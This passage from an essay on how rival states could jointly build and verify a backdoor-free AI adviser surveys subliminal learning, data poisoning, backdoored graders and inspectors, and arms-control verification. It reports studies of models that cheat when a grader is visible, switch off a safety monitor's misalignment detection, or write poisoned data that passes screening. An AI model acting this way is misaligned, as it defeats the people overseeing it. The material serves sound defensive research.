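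An inspector who distrusts the models that produced these inputs has to inspect their training too, and then the models that produced their inputs. If every model learned from two earlier ones, going back five generations could mean inspecting 62 models. The real number would be smaller because many models share ancestors, but the records soon run out. For example, K2-Horizon's data is public, but the training data of GPT-OSS and Qwen3 is not.

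Inspectors can't avoid all this by reading the synthetic text, because a model can pass on a trait through text in which nobody can see it. Reading does catch some patterns, as when K2-Horizon's developers noticed that 73% of the programming tasks ended with "Good luck!" and deleted the phrase.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

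1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
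5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. It may also bring owls into answers to everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

How often this happens depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they fine-tuned all of its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on. Using a larger number of different examples also strengthened the effect. They suspect that these conditions push the student towards a simple explanation of the data, and that "behave like something that loves cats" is simpler than thousands of separate facts about numbers. Given these results, a developer can't assume that light fine-tuning is safe.

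Inspectors who ask about the trait directly could also miss it. Many students gave "Qwen", the name of their own model family, as their favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

### Why the starting weights matter

Subliminal learning through numbers works best when teacher and student come from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from an OpenAI model, almost nothing transferred, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

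A short calculation helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Take any input, however unrelated to the trait. Let J be the table that gives the effect of each weight on each output for that input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

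s = η JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results:

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If d came from one small step of training to like owls, copying the teacher's numbers will make the student like owls slightly more or leave that preference unchanged. If the two models started from different weights, Jd would not describe the difference between their outputs, and the guarantee would not hold.

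Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that part of this pull survives when the teacher trains for many steps, as real teachers do. They tested a small network with two sets of outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with one set. The student learned only to copy the teacher's other set, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It then recognised digits much better than chance, provided it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

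The calculation doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only given an instruction, since its weights never changed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect with both instructed and fine-tuned teachers. Researchers still disagree about how the effect works with instructed teachers. One proposal is that the instruction acts like a constant push on the teacher's internal state, and the student learns that push. Another is that the trait shows only at rare points where several next numbers are about equally likely.

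### How much can pass this way?

The original method is fairly unreliable. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, tried it on four models and got a meaningful effect in only one. It also failed to transfer whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". Altering the teacher's internal state directly made single preferences transfer much more reliably and made the statements more likely, though still improbable.

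Morgulis and Hewitt's work also suggests a way to check synthetic data for a hidden bias. They froze the student's base model and trained a single list of numbers that, when added to the model's internal state, made it reproduce the suspect data. This list closely resembled the one they had used to bias the teacher. When they added it to the model's state during ordinary prompts, the answers revealed the bias well enough for another model to describe it. Inspectors could try this on any batch of synthetic data, but they would need the right base model, and the signal might be much fainter in a batch that mixed several teachers.

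Two other results make it harder to rely on screening. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden preference, even one tied to a trigger, could pass between model families despite every data-level defence they tried. Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from October 2026, which found that Claude, with full access to the safety screen, could write data that passed it and still made a smaller model misaligned.

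These experiments show that inspectors can't clear synthetic text just by reading it, and that they need to know which model wrote it. All the experiments involved fine-tuning, mostly to instil simple preferences or general bad behaviour. They don't show that a teacher could secretly train an adviser to excuse Belmark's winter shortfalls while judging everything else fairly.

Astria and Belmark have some protection because their adviser starts from random weights that no teacher shares. They would lose that protection if a half-trained copy of the adviser wrote examples for the rest of its own training. Forethought recommends extra caution with any data generated midway through training, and would allow it only if the developer has tracked and vetted its origin.

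### Inspecting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained always writes its own data. A simple version of the update is

new weights = old weights + η × (r − b) × g(attempt)

where r is the attempt's score, b is the average score for that task, and g is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. The attempt depends on the weights at that moment, so inspectors can clear the tasks and graders beforehand but have to leave the attempts until afterwards.

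Inspectors need to check the tasks as carefully as the graders. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this "Hacker Opus" cheated often on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal model elsewhere. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by announcing that they would grade it and making a grader clearly visible. The bad tasks had produced something very like a backdoor, triggered by the presence of a grader. An attacker who could choose the tasks might not need to change the grader or the training code.

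Inspectors should therefore try to cheat on each task themselves. If the adviser can score well by copying the verdict of whichever agency filed the last report, it will probably learn to do that.

Many graders are AI models, which can have backdoors too. Astria and Belmark could give the grader each ruling twice, the second time with the names of the two states and their dams swapped, and compare the scores. This wouldn't reveal a bias that needs a trigger. But the grader can influence training only through the attempts it scores, so after the run the states can have a different grader rescore every logged attempt. Even graders without backdoors will sometimes disagree, so the inspectors should check whether the disagreements mostly favour one state.

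The attempts also need checking, since somebody could insert a prepared text into the log and pass it off as the model's own work. Inspectors can load the checkpoint saved at that point in training and calculate how likely it was to write the text. A long passage that the checkpoint would almost never have produced deserves a closer look.

People can't read all the material produced in training. If the adviser makes 50 attempts at each of 20,000 practice disputes, that is a million attempts, and reading each for five minutes would take about 42 person-years. Developers use automatic monitoring, but outsiders know little about how well it resists attack. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on evaluating training tasks and monitoring training data. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its attack exercise had tested only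 one key component of the monitoring system.

### Ending the regress

The most direct way to avoid relying on untrusted earlier models is to train a small base model only on text that people have vetted. Reading 400 million tokens once would take about ten person-years, which two governments could afford. But training on so little text would make the model less capable. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 400 million weights on that amount of text, repeated until more repetition stopped helping. It averaged 43.6% on nine tests of common sense, language and knowledge, compared with 48.4% for the same model trained on plentiful fresh text. Neither model would be nearly capable enough to judge a treaty dispute. Reading the 140 billion tokens that the river adviser needs would take about 3,500 person-years, and the readers could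 still miss a pattern spread over many harmless documents.

Another option is to use synthetic data only from teachers in a different model family. This should stop most subliminal learning through unrelated data, but *Phantom Transfer* shows that it isn't a general defence, and it doesn't stop poison written in plain words. It also prevents a frontier developer from using its own latest model, which is often its best teacher. Model families also aren't fully separate. K2-Horizon's models, for example, learned from both an American and a Chinese model, so they are partly descended from each.

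The states could instead accept synthetic data only from models they had built together. They would train a first adviser without any synthetic data, then have it write practice disputes for a second. Writing as many tokens as the first adviser trained on would take at least a third of the computing used to train it. The delay would be a larger drawback, since each generation needs its own inspection and supervised run. The first adviser would also be much weaker than models already on the market. If the inspectors missed a backdoor in it, the backdoor could pass to the second adviser. Starting the second from new random weights would reduce this risk, but would mean training it from scratch.

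Old archives, which also help against planted text, solve this problem more completely, because AI played no part in producing text that the states can reliably date to before capable AI. A small model would have plenty to train on. The best-rated tier of K2-Horizon's web collection alone holds about 980 billion tokens, seven times what the adviser needs, although the states would have to exclude its recent pages. A frontier developer would find this far more restrictive, since the whole web collection holds 6.75 trillion tokens, less than a third of the 22 trillion that four of the K2-Horizon models trained on.

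Old text also contains few examples of someone working through a problem step by step, which is why K2-Horizon's developers generated so many. An adviser trained without such examples would probably reason less well. The states could partly compensate with reinforcement learning on tasks they had both approved, since the adviser would learn from its own attempts.

For the river adviser, dated archives, a small set of recent documents that people have read, and approved practice tasks would probably be enough.

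### Inspectors with the same flaw

The states would still want AI models to help inspect all this material, but earlier models would have helped produce those inspectors too. If somebody filled the web with plausible articles excusing low winter flows at dams like Belmark's, an inspector model trained on those articles might not flag them as odd in the adviser's training data.

A backdoored inspector could be worse. Forethought warns that an insider with a hidden password could take over the monitoring models that might otherwise report an attack, and that the models could pass the password from one copy to the next. The states can make this harder by giving each document to a fresh copy of the inspector that can return only a score and can't message other copies. People should also read a random sample of the documents the inspector approved, because a compromised inspector would not flag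 the dangerous ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI auditors can catch a compromised model that makes little effort to hide. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company openly, and cleared two harmless ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the three instead turned off all the monitor's misalignment detection. The exercise didn't test subtle sabotage, which is what a competent attacker would attempt.

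Two inspectors are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of poisoned documents. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of poisoned documents will get past both. But if half of each inspector's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% will. Even though the two governments are rivals, Astria's and Belmark's own models could easily share a blind spot if they had learned from the same earlier models.

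A much weaker inspector could then be the better one to pair with the stronger model. An inspector trained only on old archives might miss 40% of poisoned documents, but if its mistakes were independent of the stronger model's, the two together would miss only 4%.

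## Would rivals let each other look closely enough?

Astria and Belmark have let each other see everything so far. They risk little by doing this, because a river adviser with 7 billion weights, built by published methods, contains few secrets. Suppose instead that Astria is two years ahead in AI, and that both want an adviser close to the best Astria can make. To look for a backdoor, Belmark's engineers would have to read the training code, the settings, the data and the graders. They could then go home and build a similar model. If they also got the weights to test, they could use Astria's model without building their own.

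The openness that would show a state is keeping an agreement may also make it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. The tradeoff is probably worse for joint construction than for a treaty that only limits the size of training runs. Inspectors can learn something about size from chip counts and the power supply, but someone has to understand the code and the documents to rule out a backdoor.

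Rob Wiblin suggested to Carl Shulman that both sides inspect the data and retrain the model, but then added that in many of the most important cases they wouldn't be willing to hand over the data.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the hardest cases come early, when one state or company has a large lead. The laggard might be negotiating for a share of the proceeds and for safety standards on the leader's AI. It would like to examine that AI first, but the leader doesn't want to give up the weights, which give it much of its bargaining power. The laggard also knows less about AI, so it might not be able to judge the weights even if it had them.

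### Questioning a stronger model

As a partial remedy, Shulman proposes letting the laggard question the leader's model without trusting it. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker model may be able to detect a stronger one's lies. If Astria's model attributes a winter shortfall to Belmark's dams, Belmark can use its own model to request the gauge readings, redo the calculation, and rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes. Shulman also suggests rules borrowed from good science, such as filming experiments and stating each hypothesis beforehand.

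The aim is to find rules under which a strong model can get true answers accepted but not false ones. Shulman mentioned an early test by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to write programs with backdoors. The researchers tried several procedures for getting it to produce correct programs without backdoors, and made some progress.

With this approach, Belmark only needs to know whether a particular answer is right, not whether Astria's model has a backdoor. The approach works best when the answer depends on evidence both states can check. It works less well if only Astria can read the gauges, or if the dispute is about whether Belmark's engineers acted reasonably. Shulman thought it might help the two sides agree on some critical questions, though it might not bring all the benefits of models that both sides fully trust.

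Cross-examination also carries a risk for Astria, because a long series of detailed answers would help Belmark catch up. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Astria would probably insist on limiting the number of questions, so Belmark would have to save them for the most important disputes.

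### A red light or a green light

Arms-control inspectors faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A state that promises to dismantle a warhead may want to prove that the warhead is real, but detailed measurements could reveal its design. Treaty inspections have mostly been limited to simple measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used a neutron detector to tell one type of missile from another. Inspectors under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, used fairly crude detectors, and only to confirm that an area contained no radiation source.

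In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began to build something more ambitious, an information barrier, which is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed answer. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it learn to make them, so both countries had to keep the measurements from the inspectors.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the first version. A detector records the energies of gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares them with those of the material the host has declared. The unit shows a green light if enough of that material is present and a red light if not, then deletes the data. A later version looks for weapons-grade plutonium by checking whether

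amount of plutonium-239 / amount of plutonium-240 > T

where T is a threshold that both sides have agreed. The inspectors learn that the ratio is above T, but they don't learn the ratio itself, which the host may consider secret.

An inspector who sees only a coloured light can't tell whether the device has been rigged. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore designed it together, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they explain that they also wrote the later software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code much closer to the machine's instructions, to find out which was easier to check.

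They tried the first version in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear power called Torland and the British played inspectors from a country called Luvania. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, searched the inspectors with a metal detector, and reviewed their notes. The inspectors put glitter in the glue on each seal because Torland couldn't reproduce the random pattern if it replaced a broken seal. The barrier gave the right answer all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the bomb through its dismantling.

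That confidence deserves some caution, because nobody authenticated the host's equipment during the exercise. A more realistic exercise in Britain in 2010 went less well. The hosts kept the building plans and the construction of the containers secret, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or the detector would work. The inspectors also left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantling process.

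### Who gets to touch the machine last?

Both sides have a reason to examine a device like this in private just before using it. The host wants to be sure that it won't leak secrets, and the inspectors want to be sure that it will report truthfully. Whoever has it last could also tamper with it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around this at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory:

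1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several copies for leaks.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and one or more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspectors take the copies apart at home and compare them with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

Suppose there are ten copies, the inspectors take five home, and their examination would reveal any tampering in those five. If the host tampers with one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will take it home and discover the tampering. If the host tampers with two, its chance of getting caught rises to about 78%, and its chance of cheating successfully falls to about 9%.

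The UK-Norway project used parts of this approach. According to the UK government (2012), the host in the 2010 exercise supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and inspection. But MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are poorly understood. The host and inspectors also have to guard the chosen copy until they use it. On-site testing is also hard, because a realistic test would need kilograms of weapons material that the inspectors trust and the host can't recognise.

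For AI, rivals could use random selection to authenticate the computers that do the checking. It wouldn't help them authenticate the model, because every copy of the weights is the same, so a backdoor in one is in all of them.

### Is it really a warhead?

The UK-Norway researchers never solved what they called the initialisation problem. The UK-Norway Initiative's report on a 2011 workshop describes it roughly as the problem of how inspectors can confirm a host's claim that a box contains a warhead. Plutonium of the right grade is consistent with a warhead, but a host could put the same plutonium in a dummy and keep the real weapon.

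Joint construction avoids part of this problem, because the states watch the new model being trained from random weights and don't have to establish what an existing model is. They still face the problem with anything that Astria brings from outside. If Astria contributes a secret dataset and says that it comes from a national library, the states can use a fingerprint to check that the dataset hasn't changed since, but not to check where it came from.

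The barrier project ended in 2016, when the researchers published their designs and software. They described the device as a research tool that was not ready for real inspections. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2019) concludes that the main difficulty was making equipment that both sides could trust, rather than detecting the plutonium. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reports that Norwegian researchers were still testing the method in 2021, this time on spent reactor fuel.

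Two friendly countries worked for nine years on a device to answer one precisely defined question, and it still wasn't ready to use. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a model without a backdoor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes the related point that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI researchers have no comparable test for harmful behaviour. This is a strong objection to relying on tests of a finished model, but a weaker one to joint construction, because some questions about a model's history, such as whether two fingerprints match, have objective answers.

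### A data centre that only answers yes or no

Harack and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the information barrier. The states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre that neither could take data out of. It would work like this:

1. While Astria trains the model, its hardware produces commitments to the code, data and weights.
2. Astria sends the actual files to the neutral centre in encrypted form, and the centre checks them against the commitments.
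3. Belmark sends its own tests, which it may keep secret.
4. The centre runs the tests and releases only the results.

Replaying the training run would suit this arrangement well. The centre could repeat all or part of the run and report whether the weights matched, without showing Belmark any of Astria's code. Cryptographic proofs might one day allow the same check without a neutral site, but they are still far too slow for a whole training run.

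Inspecting the data is harder. Belmark could supply a filter to scan Astria's documents, but nobody from Belmark could read the ones it flagged. The centre could delete all the flagged documents before training, and Astria would lose little useful data if false alarms were rare. This would protect Belmark from poisoned documents that the filter detects, but not from documents that are harmful only in combination.

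Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so k answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. If Belmark may ask whether a secret setting is above any number it likes, 20 questions are enough to pick out one value from about a million. The hosts in the 2009 exercise similarly noticed that facts which are harmless separately may become sensitive when the inspectors combine them. The states should therefore agree on the questions and their number before any files enter the centre.

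Belmark's secret tests cause another dispute. Belmark could write a test whose result depends on part of Astria's code, and use it to steal that part a little at a time. Astria would want to read the tests first, but it could then prepare a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues recommend research on methods for showing that a private test does what its owner says, though they accept that these methods may never be perfect.

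A neutral site may also be expensive. Delegates at the 2011 workshop thought a dedicated site for dismantling warheads would very likely cost too much. If a checking centre for AI replayed only part of each training run, it could be much smaller than the data centre where Astria trains the model, but it would miss some tampering.

The states could instead let carefully chosen people see the secrets, as Britain and Huawei did when they gave the job to staff with British security clearance. Inspectors from a third country with no large AI industry would have less use for Astria's methods, but such a country might have few people who could understand them. Adding inspectors from several countries would make the result more credible to everyone else, but would also increase the risk that someone leaks Astria's methods. Harack and colleagues think that states could set up inspections by people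 fairly quickly, but wouldn't make an agreement depend on such inspections alone.

### What could be ready, and when?

Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about AI agreements in general. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources in a shared project, since international institutions normally show their members how they use what they receive. States can't yet verify detailed rules about what happens in each other's data centres, but they probably could after five years of serious effort. Rules about AI in weapons would remain difficult to verify even then.

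The timing depends partly on the hardware. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough data centres, and rivals would struggle to check such complicated chips for hidden functions. Separate devices that record network traffic could be much simpler. The states could make them together in older factories, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Nobody yet knows how expensive or difficult it would be to install them widely.

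These estimates are less encouraging for ruling out backdoors than they appear. Harack and colleagues mostly ask whether a state can show that its computing followed agreed rules. One such rule is "Train only on the committed files", and in five years Belmark might be able to confirm that it was followed without seeing the files. But computers can't yet check whether any of those files teach a hidden loyalty.

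Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reached a similar view after studying three types of nuclear agreement. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Part of the preparation is setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. The river adviser could be an early system of this kind. Astria and Belmark would learn to inspect and replay a training run while there were still few secrets to protect, and could add the neutral centre before trying anything more powerful.

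### Does working together make sabotage easier?

Cooperation meant to rule out backdoors could give a rival the chance to insert one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns of the same danger in jointly developed verification tools. A Belmark engineer who suggests a repair to Astria's data loader, or installs a recorder on its network, has an opportunity that Belmark would otherwise need a spy to get. Belmark has reason to worry too, because Astria knows more about AI and is probably better at hiding backdoors than Belmark is at finding them.

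MacArthur and colleagues have a sensible rule for their measuring devices: neither side may add a "black box", meaning any part the other doesn't fully understand. Joint builders could apply the same rule to code, data and equipment. But Astria would have to leave out its best secret methods or explain them to Belmark, and the joint model would then probably be worse than the one Astria could build alone.

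That is acceptable for a river adviser, since a brilliant ruling is of little use if Belmark rejects it. It would make no sense for Astria to accept both a weaker model and a rival's engineers for software that runs its own air defences. Joint construction therefore seems worth the added risk only when the parties need to rely on the same system.

### Who might do it first?

Rival states would benefit much from a model they could both trust, but they also have the most to hide from each other. The nuclear research suggests that allies would get further than rivals. A 1958 agreement allows Britain and the United States to exchange nuclear secrets, and FIIA found that they did far more work together than Britain and Norway did in the same years. In 2011, Britain and the United States practised dismantling a realistic mock warhead, with real fissile material, at a working British weapons site.

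Allies who pool money and chips for a shared model would also have a reason to let each other inspect how it is built. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, in which governments pooled control of industries that mattered to their security. Members of an AI project would still want to check for backdoors. Shulman worried that an AI built under a treaty might secretly serve one member state or one participating organisation.

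Competing firms seem less likely to inspect each other, since an inspector would need to see the secrets a competitor most wants. They might accept an outside auditor who keeps those secrets, but that would be weaker than joint construction because the firms would not be building the system together.

Secrecy may be easiest to manage between political factions within one country, because their inspectors can all hold the same security clearances and the secrets don't have to leave the country. Shulman pointed to the US Federal Election Commission, which includes both parties because neither would trust the other to referee an election alone. Shulman also thought the US military should want to be sure that no contractor could use a code word to turn the military's own AI against it. A government could make inspection by people from several parties a condition of buying such a system. The main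 obstacle is that the party in power would have to invite its opponents in, and it might be reluctant if it expected to control the AI.

I can't usefully predict when anyone will try this, but it seems reasonably clear that a government buyer or a group of allies is more likely to try it first than two rival powers are.

### The politics in late 2026

Recent policy has made cooperation between rivals harder in some ways. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. So a joint project could probably use published Chinese methods freely, but it might need permission to use the unpublished ones that inspectors would most need to see.

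The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a small step towards outside access. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it in November. They promise outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. It sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

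## How much assurance would be left after every check?

If Astria and Belmark settle their arguments about access, carry out every check on the river adviser, and find nothing wrong, the adviser could still have a backdoor. Nobody can give them a real figure for how likely that is, because nobody has measured how often inspections like these miss one. But an example with invented numbers can help them work out how the checks combine and which ones to improve.

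### The easiest way in

A cheat could plant the backdoor by any of four routes. The chances in this table are all invented.

| Route | Main checks | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Reading it, building it independently | 10% |
| Data | Filters, human readers, provenance | 50% |
| Random numbers | A jointly drawn seed | 1% |
| Swapped weights | Replay, fingerprints | 2% |

A cheat needs to get only one backdoor past the inspectors, and one who can choose the route will use the data, where the chance of success is 50%. Multiplying the four chances gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, but that is the chance that a cheat who planted four backdoors, one by each route, would get them all past the inspectors.

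The states should assume that a cheat knows which route is weakest, because engineers from both sides helped design the checks. A cheat who chose a route blindly would succeed about 16% of the time. Some attackers can use only one route. For example, a programmer who can alter the code but never touches the data has a 10% chance of success.

The weakest route also determines where extra work is worthwhile. The states could spend a year reducing the 1% for random numbers to 0.1% and be no safer against a cheat who uses the data. Better data inspection helps until its figure falls to 10%. After that, the states have to improve the code inspection too.

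All this assumes that the list of routes is complete. A route that nobody thought of is certain to escape notice. Before Shumailov and colleagues published their attack in 2021, even a careful list might have left out the order of the data.

### Updating on a clean result

Astria also needs an estimate of how likely a backdoor was before the inspection. At 10%, another invented figure, 100 out of 1,000 projects like this one would have a backdoor, always planted through the data. The inspectors would miss 50 of these. If they never raise a false alarm, all 900 honest projects would also pass, so 50 of the 950 passing projects, or about 5%, would have a backdoor. If better data inspection cut the chance of missing a backdoor from 50% to 10%, only 10 of the 910 passing projects, or about 1%, would have one.

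In general, if q is the chance that someone planted a backdoor and m is the chance that it escapes notice by the weakest route, the chance that remains after a clean inspection is

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

If Astria had wrongly used one in 100,000 for m, it would have put the remaining chance at about one in 900,000.

The answer depends heavily on q. A state that starts at 50% would still put the chance of a backdoor at 33% after the original inspection and at 9% after the improved one. The same clean report could therefore satisfy an ally but not a rival.

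### When checks multiply and when they fail together

Multiplying miss rates does work for several checks on the same route, because the poisoned material has to get past all of them. If a filter misses 50% of poisoned datasets, and human readers miss 20% of the ones that got past the filter, together they miss 10%. That would be enough to bring Astria from 5% to 1%. But the readers' 20% has to be measured on material that got past the filter, which may be much harder to spot than poisoned material in general.

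Banerjee and Aarne recommend layers of defence. They would secure the computers used for training, audit the data and the finished model, and use AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions without assuming that the model is free of backdoors. They consider all of these approaches significantly underdeveloped.

Auditing the finished model and monitoring it in use can help whichever route the cheat took, so they could lower every figure in the table. Methods that disable a backdoor without finding it could also lower the figures, for the few tasks where they work. But the gain may be smaller than tests on ordinary backdoors suggest, because a cheat can choose the kind of backdoor these methods handle worst.

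Layers also add much less if they depend on the same tool. Suppose the states run five checks on the data, each missing half of what reaches it. Together they miss about 3%. Now suppose all five use the same program to open the documents, and there is a 5% chance that a cheat has altered it to hide the poisoned ones. The overall chance of a miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 8%

Five more checks using the same program would reduce this to 5.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 5%. If the five new checks used a different program that nobody had altered, the figure would fall to about 0.25%.

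People can be a shared weakness too. If one Belmark official approves both the filter's results and the readers' reports, Belmark needs to give only one improper order to undermine both checks. The states can avoid this by each assigning different people to approve each check.

### Deterrence, secrets and records

Inspection can also prevent backdoors that it would have missed. If a successful backdoor is worth G to Belmark and getting caught costs it L, planting one pays on average only if

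m × G > (1 − m) × L

If inspectors have a 50% chance of missing a backdoor (m), cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from succeeding (G) is larger than the loss from being caught (L). If m is 10%, G has to be more than nine times L. If the risk of being caught deters enough potential cheats to reduce the chance of a backdoor before inspection (q) from 10% to 4%, the original inspection, with m at 50%, would leave about a 2% chance of a backdoor instead of 5%, even though the inspectors are no better at finding one.

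However, the states might find a backdoor and still be unable to prove that anyone planted it on purpose. Nobody showed that any of the flawed Minnesota patches was deliberate, and Belmark might hope to pass off a poisoned document as a mistake. If that excuse works four times out of five, Belmark is penalized only 10% of the time when m is 50%, and it gains from cheating whenever G is more than a fifth of L. The states could reduce this problem by making whoever contributed a harmful input pay for the new training run, whether or not anyone can prove intent.

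A cheat may also need more accomplices, which makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance per year of giving it away (again an invented figure), two people have about an 82% chance of keeping it for five years, and twenty people have about a 13% chance. Swapping the weights at a jointly guarded site might take many people, including guards and whoever signs the log, but a single employee might be able to add documents to the data. This protection is therefore also weakest where the states most need it, and it shrinks as AI systems replace people who might have talked.

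Good records would still be useful years later. The states could retrain the adviser without any documents they suspect, and they could search the old data with tools that didn't exist when they built the adviser. A cheat would therefore risk being caught by future inspectors as well as present ones. Storage is cheap for a model this small. The 140 billion tokens of text take up roughly 600 gigabytes, and the weights from 30 checkpoints take up another 420. Each state should keep its own copy, so that neither can alter the records unnoticed.

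### Harmful traits that nobody planted

The 5% and 1% figures cover only backdoors that somebody planted. Harmful traits can also arise by accident, as Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views may have done.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, demonstrated this with a small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect. Deferring to other people often led to the right answer, so training made it more common, even though the reward was accurate and nobody intended to teach the model to defer.

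Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, it reduces to

change in T = Cov(ω, s)

where T is the share of answers that have the trait, s is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and one step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, so the share rises from 50% to 60%. The equation accounts for a change after it has happened, but can't forecast how a training run will turn out.

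The river adviser could pick up a bias in the same way. If Belmark's dams are newer and really did comply in most of the practice disputes, rulings in Belmark's favour would usually score well, and the adviser might learn to favour Belmark in general. Astria would then face the bias it feared, even though nobody had planted it. Inspectors could make this less likely by swapping the two states' names in half of the disputes. They could also measure the bias at every checkpoint, following Soubki and colleagues' recommendation to track unwanted traits throughout training. Both steps would help just as much if somebody had chosen the lopsided disputes on purpose.

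In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation), OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for studying such changes. The framework, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls trait selection decomposition, is meant to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. People have mostly argued about this without numbers. If it works well on large models, inspectors might be able to find the source of a bad trait and change the training, instead of only penalising the behaviour.

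One trait of particular concern is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to notice because the two usually coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them as follows:

1. They took an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.
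2. They fine-tuned one copy of each on invented documents, according to which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse.
3. They gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task.

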